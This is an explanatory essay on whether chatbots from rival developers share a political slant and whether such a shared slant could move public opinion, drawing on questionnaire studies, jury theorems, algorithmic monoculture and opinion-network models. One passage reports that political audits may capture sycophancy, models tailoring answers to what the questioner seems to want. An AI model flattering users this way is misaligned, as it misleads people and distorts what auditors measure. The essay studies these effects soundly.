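# Do rival chatbots share a political slant, and does it push whole populations the same way?

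## Chatbot defaults, political slant and what a common cause is

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, xAI's Grok and the Chinese service DeepSeek are programs that reply to written requests in ordinary language. They all run on large language models, which are statistical systems that produce text one fragment at a time. People use them for recipes and code, and also to explain the news or help with an essay on immigration. Researchers who ask these systems political questions have often reported that the answers lean left, whichever company built the system. If that is right, someone who switches chatbots may still get much the same political influence, and small influences on millions of people could add up to a shift in public opinion.

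Americans who ask rival chatbots whether the United States should keep or abolish the death penalty can get the same side of the argument from each. Schaul (2026) tested chatbots for The Washington Post in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, and the models from OpenAI and DeepSeek both argued against the death penalty. A year earlier, Harrison (2025) reported in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that a model from Alibaba, another Chinese company, had also recommended abolition, because it "shows that human life is always valuable".

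In *AI's Political Architecture*, the Stanford political economist Andrew Hall reports that when he put the same question to Gemini and Amazon's Nova, American readers judged Gemini's answer neutral and Nova's fairly right-leaning. The Post's test also capped every answer at 30 words, which leaves little room to present a second side. A reply on the forum LessWrong, *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?*, reports that OpenAI's model gave one-sided answers much less often without the cap and the other style instructions. Rival chatbots therefore agree only to a degree, which depends partly on how the question is asked.

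### Where a default position comes from

Developers build a chatbot in stages. In the first, called pretraining, the model practises predicting what comes next in a very large collection of text, much of it from the internet. After each wrong prediction, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct continuation more probable. After enough repetitions, the model can continue almost any text plausibly. Given the opening of an editorial for or against the death penalty, it will tend to continue arguing the same side. Engineers call the resulting model a base model.

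Instruction and preference training turn the base model into one that answers questions. Developers first train it on sample requests paired with good replies. Then raters, who may be people or other AI systems, score the model's replies, and further training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. Written rules can guide the scoring. Companies also write standing instructions, which the model receives along with the user's message.

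Politics can enter at each step of training. Developers choose the text, and Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* names Wikipedia and Reddit, a discussion site whose users lean left, as major sources. Raters bring their own sense of what a fair answer is. Some evidence points to the later stages. Rozado's *An Analysis of AI Political Preferences from a European Perspective* found that the policy proposals of base models were closer to the political centre than those of the conversational models people use.

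A model's default position is the stance its answer takes when the user has neither asked for a stance nor revealed their own. A model has a default because it must return some text, and training has made some replies more probable than others. The default may be a plain recommendation, a list of arguments on both sides or a refusal. The term describes the text, whether or not the model believes anything. A balanced answer is not free of politics either. Schaul notes that many scholars regard the middle ground as a position like any other, and one that tends to benefit the stronger side.

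Users can easily change a chatbot's default stance. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) asked six models for Swedish texts on 107 policy proposals. When the request described a proposal as a bad idea, the models wrote against it at least 97% of the time on average. *Framing the Narrative* (2026), which tested ten models on American, British and Australian topics, reports that subtler signals also work. Contested terms and politically loaded premises alter the stance of an answer, and a user who states an ideology gets answers closer to it.

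A chatbot's default political slant is hard to measure because the test may affect the answers. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) links this problem to sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they seem to want to hear. A bare political questionnaire may hint at who is asking. If so, part of the lean that researchers record comes from the model adjusting to them, and an ordinary user may meet a somewhat different default.

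### Slant needs a reference point

Political slant is a tilt of default positions towards one side of a stated political scale that recurs across questions. The tilt is relative to a reference point. Hall argues that contested political questions have no ground truth that would count as unbiased, so one can only compare outputs with each other or with a chosen standard.

The simplest standard is the midpoint of a political test, but the people who wrote the test decided where that midpoint lies. Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, warns that such tests have calibration biases. A score of zero need not match the political centre of any country.

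Another standard is the average citizen. Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel (2025), in *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence*, compared ChatGPT with the average American. This standard has democratic appeal, but average opinion changes, so a model that gave the same answers for five years could gain or lose a slant.

Parliamentary votes offer a firmer record. *Uncovering political bias in large language models* (2026) compares the votes that models predict with those that parties cast, using 2,701 motions from the Dutch parliament, 10,584 from the Norwegian one and a further set from Spain. The comparison therefore covers issues on which parties had to take sides, which are not necessarily the issues people raise with chatbots.

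Finally, researchers can ask readers whether answers seem slanted. For *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models*, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) collected 180,126 judgements from 10,007 Americans, who compared answers from 24 models. This method will miss a slant too subtle for readers to notice, and, as Hall conceded to Harrison, an accurate answer may not seem neutral to people. Developers also test their own models. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* describes about 500 prompts on 100 topics that the company uses to check its models for objectivity. Hall objects that the public has little reason to trust companies that grade themselves.

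The choice of standard can reverse a finding about a chatbot's political slant. When Brookings researchers gave Grok two political quizzes, it had moved clearly to the right of earlier results on one, but the other placed it on the left as an "establishment liberal".

A change of country can do the same, as the death penalty again shows. In the United States, the answer that the state should never execute a murderer is on the left, and slightly to the left even of the average Democrat. In July 2026, 66% of American adults favoured the death penalty for murder, according to the Pew Research Center survey analysis *Most Americans Favor the Death Penalty for Those Convicted of Murder* (Oliphant and Cerda, 2026). Among Republicans and those who lean towards them, the share was 84%. Democrats split almost evenly, 51% to 48%, while the party's liberal wing opposed executions by 62% to 38%.

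In Sweden the same answer restates the constitution. One article of the Riksdag's *The Instrument of Government* (2024), the basic law published by the Swedish parliament, reads in full, "There shall be no capital punishment." In May 2026 a member of the socialist Left Party asked the government whether it would do more to end executions worldwide. The foreign minister of the centre-right government, Malmer Stenergard (2026), replied in *Sveriges arbete mot dödsstraff* that the death penalty was cruel, inhuman and irreversible, and that Sweden opposed it in all circumstances. A chatbot that gives this answer is therefore centrist in Stockholm but on the left in Houston.

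### Two axes, and the WEIRD societies

A single left-right line also merges opinions that do not always go together; someone may want both high taxes and long prison sentences. Many researchers therefore use a map with two axes. The economic axis runs from left (redistribution and public services) to right (free markets and low taxes). The social axis runs from libertarian (wide personal freedom) to authoritarian (more weight on order and obedience). The Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz of 62 statements, turns a respondent's answers into one point on this map.

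On the map, an opinion about the death penalty belongs to the social axis, which is separate from economic questions such as taxes. Americans still call opposition to the death penalty "left". Swedish politicians tend to reserve the word for economics. When a survey asked members of the Riksdag to define left and right in their own words, economic matters dominated the replies, according to Uppsala University, in *What do members of parliament actually mean by left and right?* (2025). So "the chatbot leans left" can mean different things to an American pollster and a Swedish legislator.

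A model that answered at random would score near the middle of the map, so a central score is not enough to show that a model is moderate. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that capable models will land in the libertarian-left quarter, while the smallest models will often score near the centre because their answers barely depend on the content of the statements.

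Psychologists use the term WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) for the societies that supply most of their research subjects. Ceren Budak of the University of Michigan told Schaul that the data behind AI models tends to reflect the values of people in those societies. A WEIRD lean is separate from a left or right lean. Sweden and the United States are both WEIRD but differ on the death penalty, so a model could match the average voter in either country and still have a WEIRD lean.

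The two kinds of lean can still overlap. The LessWrong reply argues that developers sell one model to users in Houston, Nairobi and Paris, and that the resulting international outlook seems liberal in America because even conservatives in most other English-speaking countries accept publicly funded health care. If so, some of what Americans perceive as partisanship reflects political norms in other countries.

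### Convergence is a different thing from slant

Convergence means that models from different developers have default positions close to one another, wherever those positions fall politically. Slant is their distance from a reference point. On a scale from −10 on the left to +10 on the right, with 0 as the reference point, three rival models that score −1, 0 and +1 converge and have no slant as a group. If they score −9, −4 and +1 instead, their average is −4, so the group clearly slants left, but the models are far enough apart that a user who switched from one to another would notice.

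Real results resemble both patterns. In Bruinsma and colleagues' Swedish test, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral had closely related profiles across the 107 proposals. The Social Democrats were numerically the nearest party to all six models, but no model was nearer to one party than to another by a statistically reliable margin. The Post's test looks more like the scattered case. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its short answers, while Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93%, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.

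For someone choosing a vendor, convergence matters more than slant, because it determines whether the choice makes any difference. Slant is the direction in which a model would push users' opinions. Models that converged on the exact centre would still be a shared influence. If they persuaded anyone, they would draw socialists to the right and conservatives to the left, narrowing the range of opinion without moving its average.

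### One cause behind many answers

A common cause is a single factor that affects many people or models at once and so makes their views or answers correlated. Miyazaki and Hall (2026) traced a small example in Japan's 2026 general election. They gave five models from three companies the profiles of invented voters, and for voters with left-leaning policy views, all five converged on the Japanese Communist Party, even though other parties held similar positions. They attribute this to the party's website, which carries its newspaper and is fully open, so models with web search could draw on it and reach the same recommendation without the companies copying one another.

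The worry about chatbots involves a common cause at two levels. Training on similar text and toward similar ideas of a good answer could make the models alike. Similar models would then influence everyone who consults them in the same way. Relatives and colleagues usually influence a person in different directions, so much of their effect cancels out.

Two questions follow, and they call for different evidence. One is whether rival chatbots share a slant, which researchers can study by questioning the models. The other is whether a shared slant moves populations, which requires evidence about people. Identical chatbots that nobody consulted about politics would move no one. For the worry to hold, four claims have to be true together:

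1. The default positions of the chatbots in wide use are shared, so that a change of vendor brings no real change of influence.
2. Politically relevant answers from these chatbots reach a large part of the population.
3. The answers change what people think, for long enough to matter.
4. No opposing influence offsets the change.

Any step in this argument can fail. If a chatbot adapts to its users, they may not share a default, even within a single product. If a conservative and a socialist each get answers fitted to what they have revealed about themselves, the chatbot pushes them apart rather than in the same direction. Partisan media, friends, users' own distrust of machines, or chatbots built to lean the other way could also offset a shared push. It is uncertain whether chatbots of this last kind really lean that way. Arya, a chatbot that the right-wing social network Gab advertises as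 conservative, came out at the far right of a political quiz in the Brookings test, but in Schaul's test it gave left-leaning answers twelve times as often as right-leaning ones.

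## When separate influences cancel and when a shared one adds up

Small influences on many people can vanish in the total or survive in full, depending on whether they point the same way. Suppose that chatbots' political answers move each user slightly along the left-right scale from −10 to +10. On any one issue, a user's nudge then has three parts:

nudge = shared offset + developer's deviation + individual noise

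The shared offset is the average tilt across all developers and issues. The developer's deviation is the difference between that average and the tilt of one company's model on this issue. Individual noise is whatever is specific to one user, such as how they word a question or their mood when they read the answer.

Independent errors partly offset one another, so the noise almost disappears in the average over a whole population. The average error is typically the size of a single error divided by the square root of the number of people. If noise typically moves a user by two points, its average over four million users is about 2/2,000, or a thousandth of a point. No individual would notice a shared offset of a tenth of a point, but in the average it is a hundred times larger than the noise, and adding users does not shrink it. Each developer's own deviation also remains, in proportion to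 the company's share of users.

### How many voices a market contains

Deviations average out poorly because there are few developers, and they average out even less if the developers deviate together. Suppose n developers have equal shares of users. Let σ² be the variance of each developer's deviation across issues, meaning its average squared distance from its mean, and let ρ be the correlation between any two developers' deviations. If ρ is positive, then on issues where one company's model is further left than usual, its rivals' models tend to be as well.

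The sum of the n deviations has a variance made up of n terms of σ² and n(n − 1) terms of ρσ², one for each ordered pair of developers. Dividing the sum by n to get the average divides its variance by n², which leaves:

variance of the average = σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n

If m uncorrelated developers shared the market equally, the variance would be σ²/m. Setting the two expressions equal gives the effective number of independent voices:

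effective voices = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Six developers whose models' deviations are uncorrelated count as six separate influences, but at a correlation (ρ) of 0.8 they count as only 6/(1 + 5 × 0.8), or 1.2. Their average deviation then varies from issue to issue about 91% as much as a single developer's. Adding more developers would hardly reduce that variation, because the effective number of influences can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 1.25 here.

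In real markets, users are also unevenly divided among developers. If s is each developer's share of users, the variance becomes σ²[(1 − ρ)Σs² + ρ], where Σs² is the sum of the squared shares. The number of voices is 1 divided by the expression in square brackets. With shares of 60, 20, 10 and 10 per cent, Σs² is 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.42, so even with no correlation these four companies amount to about 2.4 voices.

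| Market | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 developers, equal shares | 6 | 3 | 1.2 |
| 100 developers, equal shares | 100 | 4.8 | 1.25 |
| 4 developers with 60, 20, 10 and 10 per cent | 2.4 | 1.9 | 1.1 |

The same correlation affects how much a user gains by switching chatbots. The typical gap between two companies' models on an issue is σ√(2(1 − ρ)), or about 1.4σ when they are uncorrelated and 0.6σ when ρ is 0.8. The gap also shrinks with σ, so models with tiny deviations will agree closely even if those deviations are uncorrelated.

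A market can have many independent voices and still be slanted, because averaging does not remove an offset that all the developers share. The effective number of voices describes only how far the average swings around that offset. If a hundred developers deviate independently around a tilt of −1, their average will still be close to −1.

### Nudges that cancel in the total

Opposite nudges leave the average unchanged, but they still change people's opinions. If half a population is at −3 and half at +3, the mean is 0 and the variance is 9. If chatbots push everyone one point further in the direction they already lean, the mean stays at 0 but the variance rises to 16. If they push everyone one point towards the centre, the variance falls to 4. If the direction of the push is unrelated to prior opinion, the variance rises only to 10. Everyone moves one point in all three cases, but a poll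 that reported only the mean would show no change.

*Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) measures polarisation on a yes-or-no policy as p(1 − p), where p is the share of the public in favour. The measure is highest when opinion splits evenly. It depends only on how many people are on each side, so it stays the same if equal numbers switch in each direction. If a push in one direction moves support from 20% to 40%, however, the measure rises from 0.16 to 0.24.

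Kunievsky studies leaders who can pay to shift opinion and need a majority to act. A single leader who may later want the opposite policy gains from keeping the public near an even split, because a small push can then change the majority. When two opposed leaders alternate in power, each also has a reason to build a lopsided majority that would be expensive for the other to overturn. Rivalry between persuaders pushing in opposite directions can therefore either deepen or reduce division.

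### What a common cause does to a correlation

In *The Direction of Time* (1956), the philosopher Hans Reichenbach set out the standard account of why separate things vary together. His common cause principle applies when two events, A and B, happen together more often than chance would produce, so that the probability of both exceeds the product of their separate probabilities. According to this principle, either one event causes the other, or an earlier event C causes both. In the second case, C "screens off" A from B, which means that once someone knows whether C happened, learning about A gives no further information about B.

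The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) gives numbers for Reichenbach's example of a touring theatre company. The leading man and the leading lady each have a 17% chance of falling ill. If their illnesses were unrelated, both would be ill about 2.9% of the time, but the true figure is 7.3% because they eat at the same restaurants, which serve tainted food 10% of the time. After a tainted meal each actor has an 80% chance of illness, and otherwise 10%. Among the tainted meals alone, the correlation disappears, as both fall ill 64% of the time, which is 80% of 80%.

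Shared training text can make the slants of rival chatbots correlate, and a shared chatbot can do the same to the views of voters who have never met. Several common causes may operate at once, in which case controlling for one does not remove the correlation. For example, models that share both their pretraining text and their raters' idea of a good answer would still vary together after a researcher controlled for the text.

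The principle links a general pattern to a general cause, so it cannot establish the cause of a single case. When both actors are ill on the same night, there is still a 12% chance that the food was fine. The principle also applies only when answers vary. If two models recommend abolishing the death penalty every time anyone asks, the probability that both do so is 1, which equals the product of their separate probabilities, so there is no correlation to explain. Researchers therefore have to compare answers over many questions.

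Finally, the two events must be distinct. In one supposed counterexample, a dart lands at random on a board, and hits on a small circle correlate with hits on a larger one only because the small circle lies inside the larger. Similarly, an app that resells another company's model under a new name is not a separate source, and counting it as one overstates how many sources agree.

### Why a large crowd can stay wrong

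The most famous argument for trusting large groups assumes there are no such common causes. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published it in 1785. Suppose a group chooses between two answers, one of them correct, by majority vote. If each member has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and the members' errors are independent, the majority's chance of being right rises with the size of the group and approaches certainty. For example, if each member is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time in a group of 11 and about 98% of the time in a group of 101.

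Voters can lack the independence this result requires even when they vote in secret. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), voters who never influence one another may still share evidence, concepts or even a noisy room, and these common causes usually lead them to make the same mistakes.

Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, worked out how shared evidence affects a jury. In Condorcet's model, each juror in effect receives a separate clue about whether the defendant is guilty, whereas in theirs, all the jurors independently interpret one body of evidence shaped by the truth. That evidence sometimes misleads even a perfect reader, as when the wind carries an innocent person's hair to the crime scene. An observer who knows that a defendant is guilty and sees ten jurors vote to acquit should expect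 the eleventh to do the same, because the ten votes suggest that the evidence is misleading.

Suppose the evidence points to the truth 90% of the time, and each juror reads it correctly 70% of the time. A single juror is then right with probability 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 66%, because a juror who misreads misleading evidence reaches the right verdict. The table compares these jurors with others who are also right 66% of the time but whose errors are independent.

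| Number of jurors | Majority correct, independent errors | Majority correct, shared evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 66% |
| 11 | 87% | 84% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 90% |
| 1 million | almost 100% | 90% |

Additional jurors correct one another's misreadings, so the majority comes ever closer to the best interpretation of the evidence. But the group's accuracy cannot exceed 90%, because the evidence itself may be misleading. If guilt and innocence were equally likely at the outset, and the evidence was equally reliable in both cases, even a unanimous guilty vote by millions of jurors would justify no more than 90% confidence in guilt, so a court that required 95% could never convict.

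Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, proved a more general theorem, summed up as "large crowds are fallible but better than small groups". They let the shared circumstances be helpful, neutral or misleading, and require only that helpful ones be at least as common as equally strong misleading ones. As a group grows, its accuracy approaches the share of cases where the circumstances are helpful plus half the share where they are neutral. If 70% of cases are helpful, 20% neutral and 10% misleading, accuracy levels off at 80%.

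A chatbot that most voters consult becomes part of their shared evidence. The result applies most directly to factual questions, such as whether executions deter murder, because a jury theorem assumes that the question has a correct answer regardless of how people vote. Philosophers disagree about whether moral questions have such an answer.

### What pooling people's values can correct

Some proposals for guiding AI would have developers combine the values of many people, so that no small group decides how a system behaves. The arithmetic that applies to juries and nudges limits what this can achieve. We can treat each person's stated value as the one they would hold after careful thought, plus a distortion that everyone shares, plus a personal error. Combining many people's stated values reduces the effect of the personal errors but not of the shared distortion.

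If personal errors are typically two points and the shared distortion is half a point, the average of a 100-person panel has a typical sampling error of 0.2 points. A panel of 10,000 reduces that to 0.02, but its average is still half a point off. Taking the median instead of the mean does not help, because the distortion moves the middle person by half a point too. A perfectly representative sample does not help either, because the people in it share the population's distortion.

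This matters if chatbots have already influenced the people on the panel, because developers who pooled those people's values to correct a model's slant would partly be measuring the slant itself. The influence is not necessarily a distortion. Someone who changes their mind after reading a sound argument has arguably come closer to their considered values, but the arithmetic would be the same if they had been manipulated.

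Discussion gives the panel's members more sources in common, so their opinions become less independent. But it also gives each person a wider range of sources, which usually improves individual judgement, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on jury theorems. For a panel of chatbot users, that benefit depends on whether anyone brings in something the others' chatbots had not already told them.

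### Algorithmic monoculture

Computer scientists have studied a related problem in hiring and lending. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, define algorithmic monoculture as many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where one pathogen can destroy a region planted with a single crop. They show that algorithmic monoculture can do harm even without a comparable shock.

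In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. They choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can rank candidates with its own evaluator, whose errors are independent of the other firm's, or with a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. Under two conditions on how the rankings behave, there is always some level of accuracy at which each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever its rival does. At that same level, both firms would do better on average if both kept their own evaluators.

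The firm that chooses second bears the loss. If both firms use the algorithm, the second must take the next name on a list whose errors have already affected the first choice. If it used its own evaluator, it would rank the remaining candidates afresh. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to a committee filling two posts, which can either hire the top two names on today's list or hire the first and meet again tomorrow to re-rank the rest. When the first of the two conditions holds, the committee does better to meet again.

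Citizens forming opinions are in a slightly different position, because one person's holding an opinion does not use it up for others, so the theorem does not establish that a shared chatbot makes public opinion worse. Condorcet's setting is a closer parallel. If 101 voters are each independently right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 98% of the time. If they all followed a chatbot that is right 80% of the time, each voter would be right more often, but the majority would be right only 80% of the time.

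Rival chatbots are different systems, so the more relevant case is systems that share only some of their parts. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) studied this case in *Picking on the Same Person*, focusing on outcome homogenisation, where the same people get a bad result from every decision-maker. They measure it by taking the observed rate at which all systems fail the same person and dividing it by the rate expected if the failures were unrelated. If three employers each reject 20% of applicants independently, 0.8% of applicants will be rejected by all three. An observed rate of 8% would give a score of 10. Two events score above 1 exactly when they are correlated in Reichenbach's sense, and the two actors' illnesses would score about 2.5.

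Bommasani and colleagues expected that systems with more shared components would fail the same people more often. They first trained simple prediction models on credit and census records, using either the same sample of people for every model or separate samples from the same source. Models trained on the same sample generally did fail the same people more often, though there were exceptions. The two groups had nearly identical error rates, so testing each model's accuracy would have missed the difference.

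Sharing a model gave less consistent results. The researchers built classifiers for photographs of celebrities, some by adapting one large pretrained model and some from scratch. They had predicted otherwise, but the ones built from scratch were the most homogeneous. The researchers suspect that these had all picked up quirks of the celebrity photographs, while broader pretraining kept the others from doing so. Among the text classifiers adapted from a shared model, those that left it unchanged were the most alike. Shared components can thus make systems behave alike, but knowing which components they share isn't enough to predict how alike they will be. These experiments also used small classifiers, which are far simpler than chatbots.

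### Nudges that travel through a network

The influences discussed so far affect only the person who receives them. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) examines how they can spread on platforms where an AI system edits or explains what people write to one another. LinkedIn, for example, had a tool for improving posts, which it withdrew after more than two years. When the researchers asked models to edit posts on contested topics while preserving their meaning, the edits still shifted the stance, mostly in similar directions across five model families.

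Their model extends a standard one by the sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen. Each person holds an opinion between 0 (against) and 1 (in favour) and starts from an innate opinion. In every round, people update as follows:

new opinion = λ × innate opinion + (1 − λ) × weighted average of neighbours' opinions as they appear after editing

The number λ measures stubbornness, the weight people keep on their starting opinion. In the simplest version, the AI's editing replaces an opinion x with mx + (1 − m)ν, where ν is the position the AI leaves unchanged. A smaller m means a stronger pull towards ν. Tsirtsis and colleagues compare the AI to an invisible neighbour who tells everyone the same thing in every round.

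They then ask how far the population's average moves in the long run, relative to the "one-off bias", the average change from editing everyone's innate opinion once. If everyone is equally stubborn, all posts pass through the AI and each person exerts the same total influence on others, the answer is:

long-run shift = one-off bias × (1 − λ)/(λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

If the average innate opinion is 0.40, the AI's position is 0.80 and m is 0.9, one round of editing moves the average post to 0.44, a one-off bias of 0.04. With a stubbornness (λ) of 0.3, the average opinion rises to 0.428 after the first round and 0.446 after the second, then settles near 0.476. The final shift of 0.076 is 1.9 times the one-off bias because people who have moved write new posts from their new position, and the AI edits those as well. The network amplifies the bias whenever m(1 − λ) is greater than λ, which in this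 example means a stubbornness below about 0.47. At a stubbornness of 0.6, the final shift is only 0.025, less than the one-off bias.

Tsirtsis and colleagues also simulated opinions and how they changed on a real network of about 80,000 Twitter users, using editing patterns measured from Google's Gemma 3 model. On abortion, with 60% of users letting the AI edit their posts, the shift in opinion reached 8.9 times the one-off bias. It was largest when opinion was almost evenly divided and the AI favoured the minority side. The 8.9 figure is the top of a range that depends on how stubborn users are assumed to be, and a large multiple of a small bias may still be small. The researchers call for a large study of actual users.

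Their model has a single AI system, but the simple version extends easily to rivals. Suppose each developer's system pulls equally hard towards its own position. Under the same assumptions about influence, the population's average depends only on the average of those positions, weighted by market share. Positions on opposite sides cancel, while anything they have in common spreads through the network at full strength.

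### When influenced users supply the next model's data

Tsirtsis and colleagues keep the AI's behaviour fixed. In practice, developers train new models on newer text, some of it written by people whom earlier models influenced or helped with the writing. This could create a feedback loop in which a model shifts its users' views and their text then shifts the next model further in the same direction.

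How far the loop moves opinion depends on whether people return towards their original views. Suppose each new model sits two points to the left of the population whose text it learns from, and people move a tenth of the way towards the model. The first generation of models then shifts opinion by 0.2 points. If people's upbringing and circumstances keep drawing them back to where they began, the total shift levels off at about 0.22 points. If each generation of users instead starts from where the last one ended, opinion moves another 0.2 points each time, reaching two points after ten generations of models, with no upper limit in this calculation.

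Developers can break the loop, for instance by filtering AI-written text out of the training data or by using preference training to keep the chatbot's default position fixed. If they do neither, the loop may also make rival chatbots more alike, since all of them would learn from the same public, whose views chatbots had already influenced.

### Talk, resistance and other sources

Friends, distrust and other news sources can all weaken a shared push, but each works differently in the arithmetic.

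Conversation mainly spreads a nudge from person to person. If people influence one another equally, someone who moves left draws friends slightly to the left while they draw that person back, and the group's average stays where the nudge put it. Conversation reduces a shared nudge when it brings in people whom the nudge did not reach or who have reasons to reject it. Talking with friends who all consulted similar chatbots does less to reduce it.

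Resistance makes the effect smaller. In the network model, the push is damped rather than amplified when people are very stubborn, as the example with λ at 0.6 showed. But the shift reaches zero only if people ignore everyone else completely. Differences in how much individuals distrust a chatbot don't cancel the push. If half the users ignore it and the other half move by a fifth of a point, the average still moves by a tenth of a point. The average would move in the other direction only if enough people reacted against the chatbot by moving the opposite way.

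Other sources dilute the push proportionally. If chatbots supply a twentieth of the influence on someone's view of an issue, and their position is two points to the left of everything else that person hears, the person's view shifts left by a tenth of a point. Only measurement can show whether the real figures are close to these. The push cancels fully only if many people also share an opposing influence, such as a partisan television channel or a chatbot with the opposite lean.

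Tsirtsis and colleagues found a contrary lean of this kind on X, where users can ask Grok to explain a post. They had Grok explain 39 posts in favour of abortion rights and 39 against. Of its claims about the posts in favour, 35% supported the post and 10% opposed it. Most of its claims about the posts against were supportive, and only 4% were opposed. The researchers traced the difference to one line in X's instructions, a request for insights "challenging mainstream narratives". Gemma's edits of posts on the same topic had leaned the other way.

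## Questionnaire studies and a test on real referendum votes

Researchers most often look for a shared slant by giving many models the same political questionnaire and comparing the scores. They usually use the Political Compass Test, which offers four answers to each statement, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option.

### How a model takes a political test

A researcher normally sends the model one statement at a time, with an opening question, the four answers and an instruction to pick one. A program converts each reply into a choice, and a formula turns the choices into a score. Researchers who run a model on their own machines can instead read the probability it assigns to each answer and use those probabilities to score the average answer, so the result doesn't depend on a single randomly sampled reply.

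The test's publishers keep the formula private, but *Navigating the digital spectrum* reconstructs it from the scores the test's website returned for 372 sets of random answers. Eighteen statements count only towards the economic score and 43 only towards the social one. The remaining statement, about monopolies, affects neither. On scales from −10 to +10, switching the answer to one statement from one extreme to the other moves the economic score by an average of 1.11 points if the statement is economic, or the social score by an average of 0.47 if it is social.

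With these weights, a single set of random answers typically scores about 2 points from zero on the economic axis and 1.2 on the social one, so a model that scores −2 once may have no economic lean. Random answers fall in the libertarian-left quarter only about one time in four, so finding many models there is much stronger evidence of a lean than any one model's position.

### The libertarian-left cluster

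The best-known early survey, David Rozado's *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024), covered 24 models that are now several generations old. According to Azzopardi and Moshfeghi (2025), in *POW*, 23 of them were left of centre. A year earlier, Rozado had given ChatGPT 15 different tests, 14 of which placed it on the left. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the Political Compass partly on the grounds that Rozado's results pointed the same way across different tests.

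Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested 26 newer models, including GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. Each model took the Political Compass and two similar online quizzes, SapplyValues and 8Values, ten times. On the Political Compass, 96.3% of the models fell in the libertarian-left quarter. On 8Values, no model scored near an extreme.

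To see how far the wording mattered, Sakhawat and colleagues gave seven of the models ten different introductions to the same tests. They then calculated how much of the variation in scores came from each source:

η² = variation due to one factor / total variation

On the 8Values economic scale, the choice of model explained 98.1% of the variation in answers and the introduction explained 0.4%. Across the five scales listed, the model explained between 90% and 98%, and the introduction at most 1.7%.

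The scores are therefore repeatable, but they differ between models. If all seven models had given identical answers, model identity would have explained none of the variation. It explained 98%, so the differences between models are large compared with the changes caused by a new introduction, though they could still be small in political terms. Sakhawat and colleagues also left the test statements unchanged because they thought rewording a standard test might invalidate it.

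The models' "libertarian" scores seem to reflect progressive views on culture more than suspicion of the state. Across the models, the social score on the Political Compass had almost no correlation (0.03) with the SapplyValues scale for attitudes to authority, but a strong one (0.72) with its scale for cultural progressivism. Economic scores were more consistent, with correlations above 0.9 among the three tests.

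### Swiss legislators as a yardstick

*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) compared models' answers with those of members of a real parliament, a comparison that online quizzes don't offer. It used the questionnaire from Smartvote, a Swiss service that matches voters with candidates who have answered the same policy questions, such as whether the country should have a minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month. The comparison group was 184 members of the 200-seat National Council, all from the six main parties, who had filled in the questionnaire for the 2023 election. Barmettler put the questions to 72 models and dropped six, most of them for refusing too often. The remaining 66 came from 27 model families and five countries.

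The model was given each question in German, with arguments for and against, and had to answer yes (100 points), rather yes (75), rather no (25) or no (0). Eight of the 75 questions ask respondents to divide up a budget, which did not fit this scale. Leaving them out removed some of the issues on which left and right differ most.

Barmettler then drew a political map from the legislators' answers alone, using principal component analysis. This method finds the combination of questions on which the legislators differ most and makes it the first axis, then makes the largest remaining difference the second. The two axes captured 66.8% of the variation in the legislators' answers, and the parties lined up along the first in nearly their usual left-right order. Barmettler placed the models on the map only afterwards, so their answers did not affect where the centre was.

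All 66 models fell in one small region to the left of the average legislator. The middle of the cluster was closest to two moderate parties, the Green Liberals and the Centre, though individual models ranged from the Social Democrats to the Centre. The models varied less along the left-right axis than the members of four of the six parties did.

A model's country of origin, licence type and release date made no detectable difference. The p-value was 0.87 both for country and for open versus closed licences, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large 87% of the time. For release date, Barmettler compared 12 pairs of older and newer models and found that six had moved in each direction. That comparison was weak, because even if three-quarters of all models drifted the same way, 12 pairs would reveal it only about 39% of the time.

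Peng, Yang and Lee (2024), in *Beyond Partisan Leaning*, also found that neither a model's size nor its openness strongly predicted its politics. Sakhawat and colleagues, however, found closed models more culturally progressive than open ones, with a p-value below 10⁻²⁵. A p-value that small is hardly possible with 26 models unless repeated runs of each model are counted as separate evidence, so the difference is probably less certain than it looks.

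To compare a model with a legislator, Barmettler used a score based on squared differences:

agreement = 100 × (1 − average of (model's answer − legislator's answer)² / 100²)

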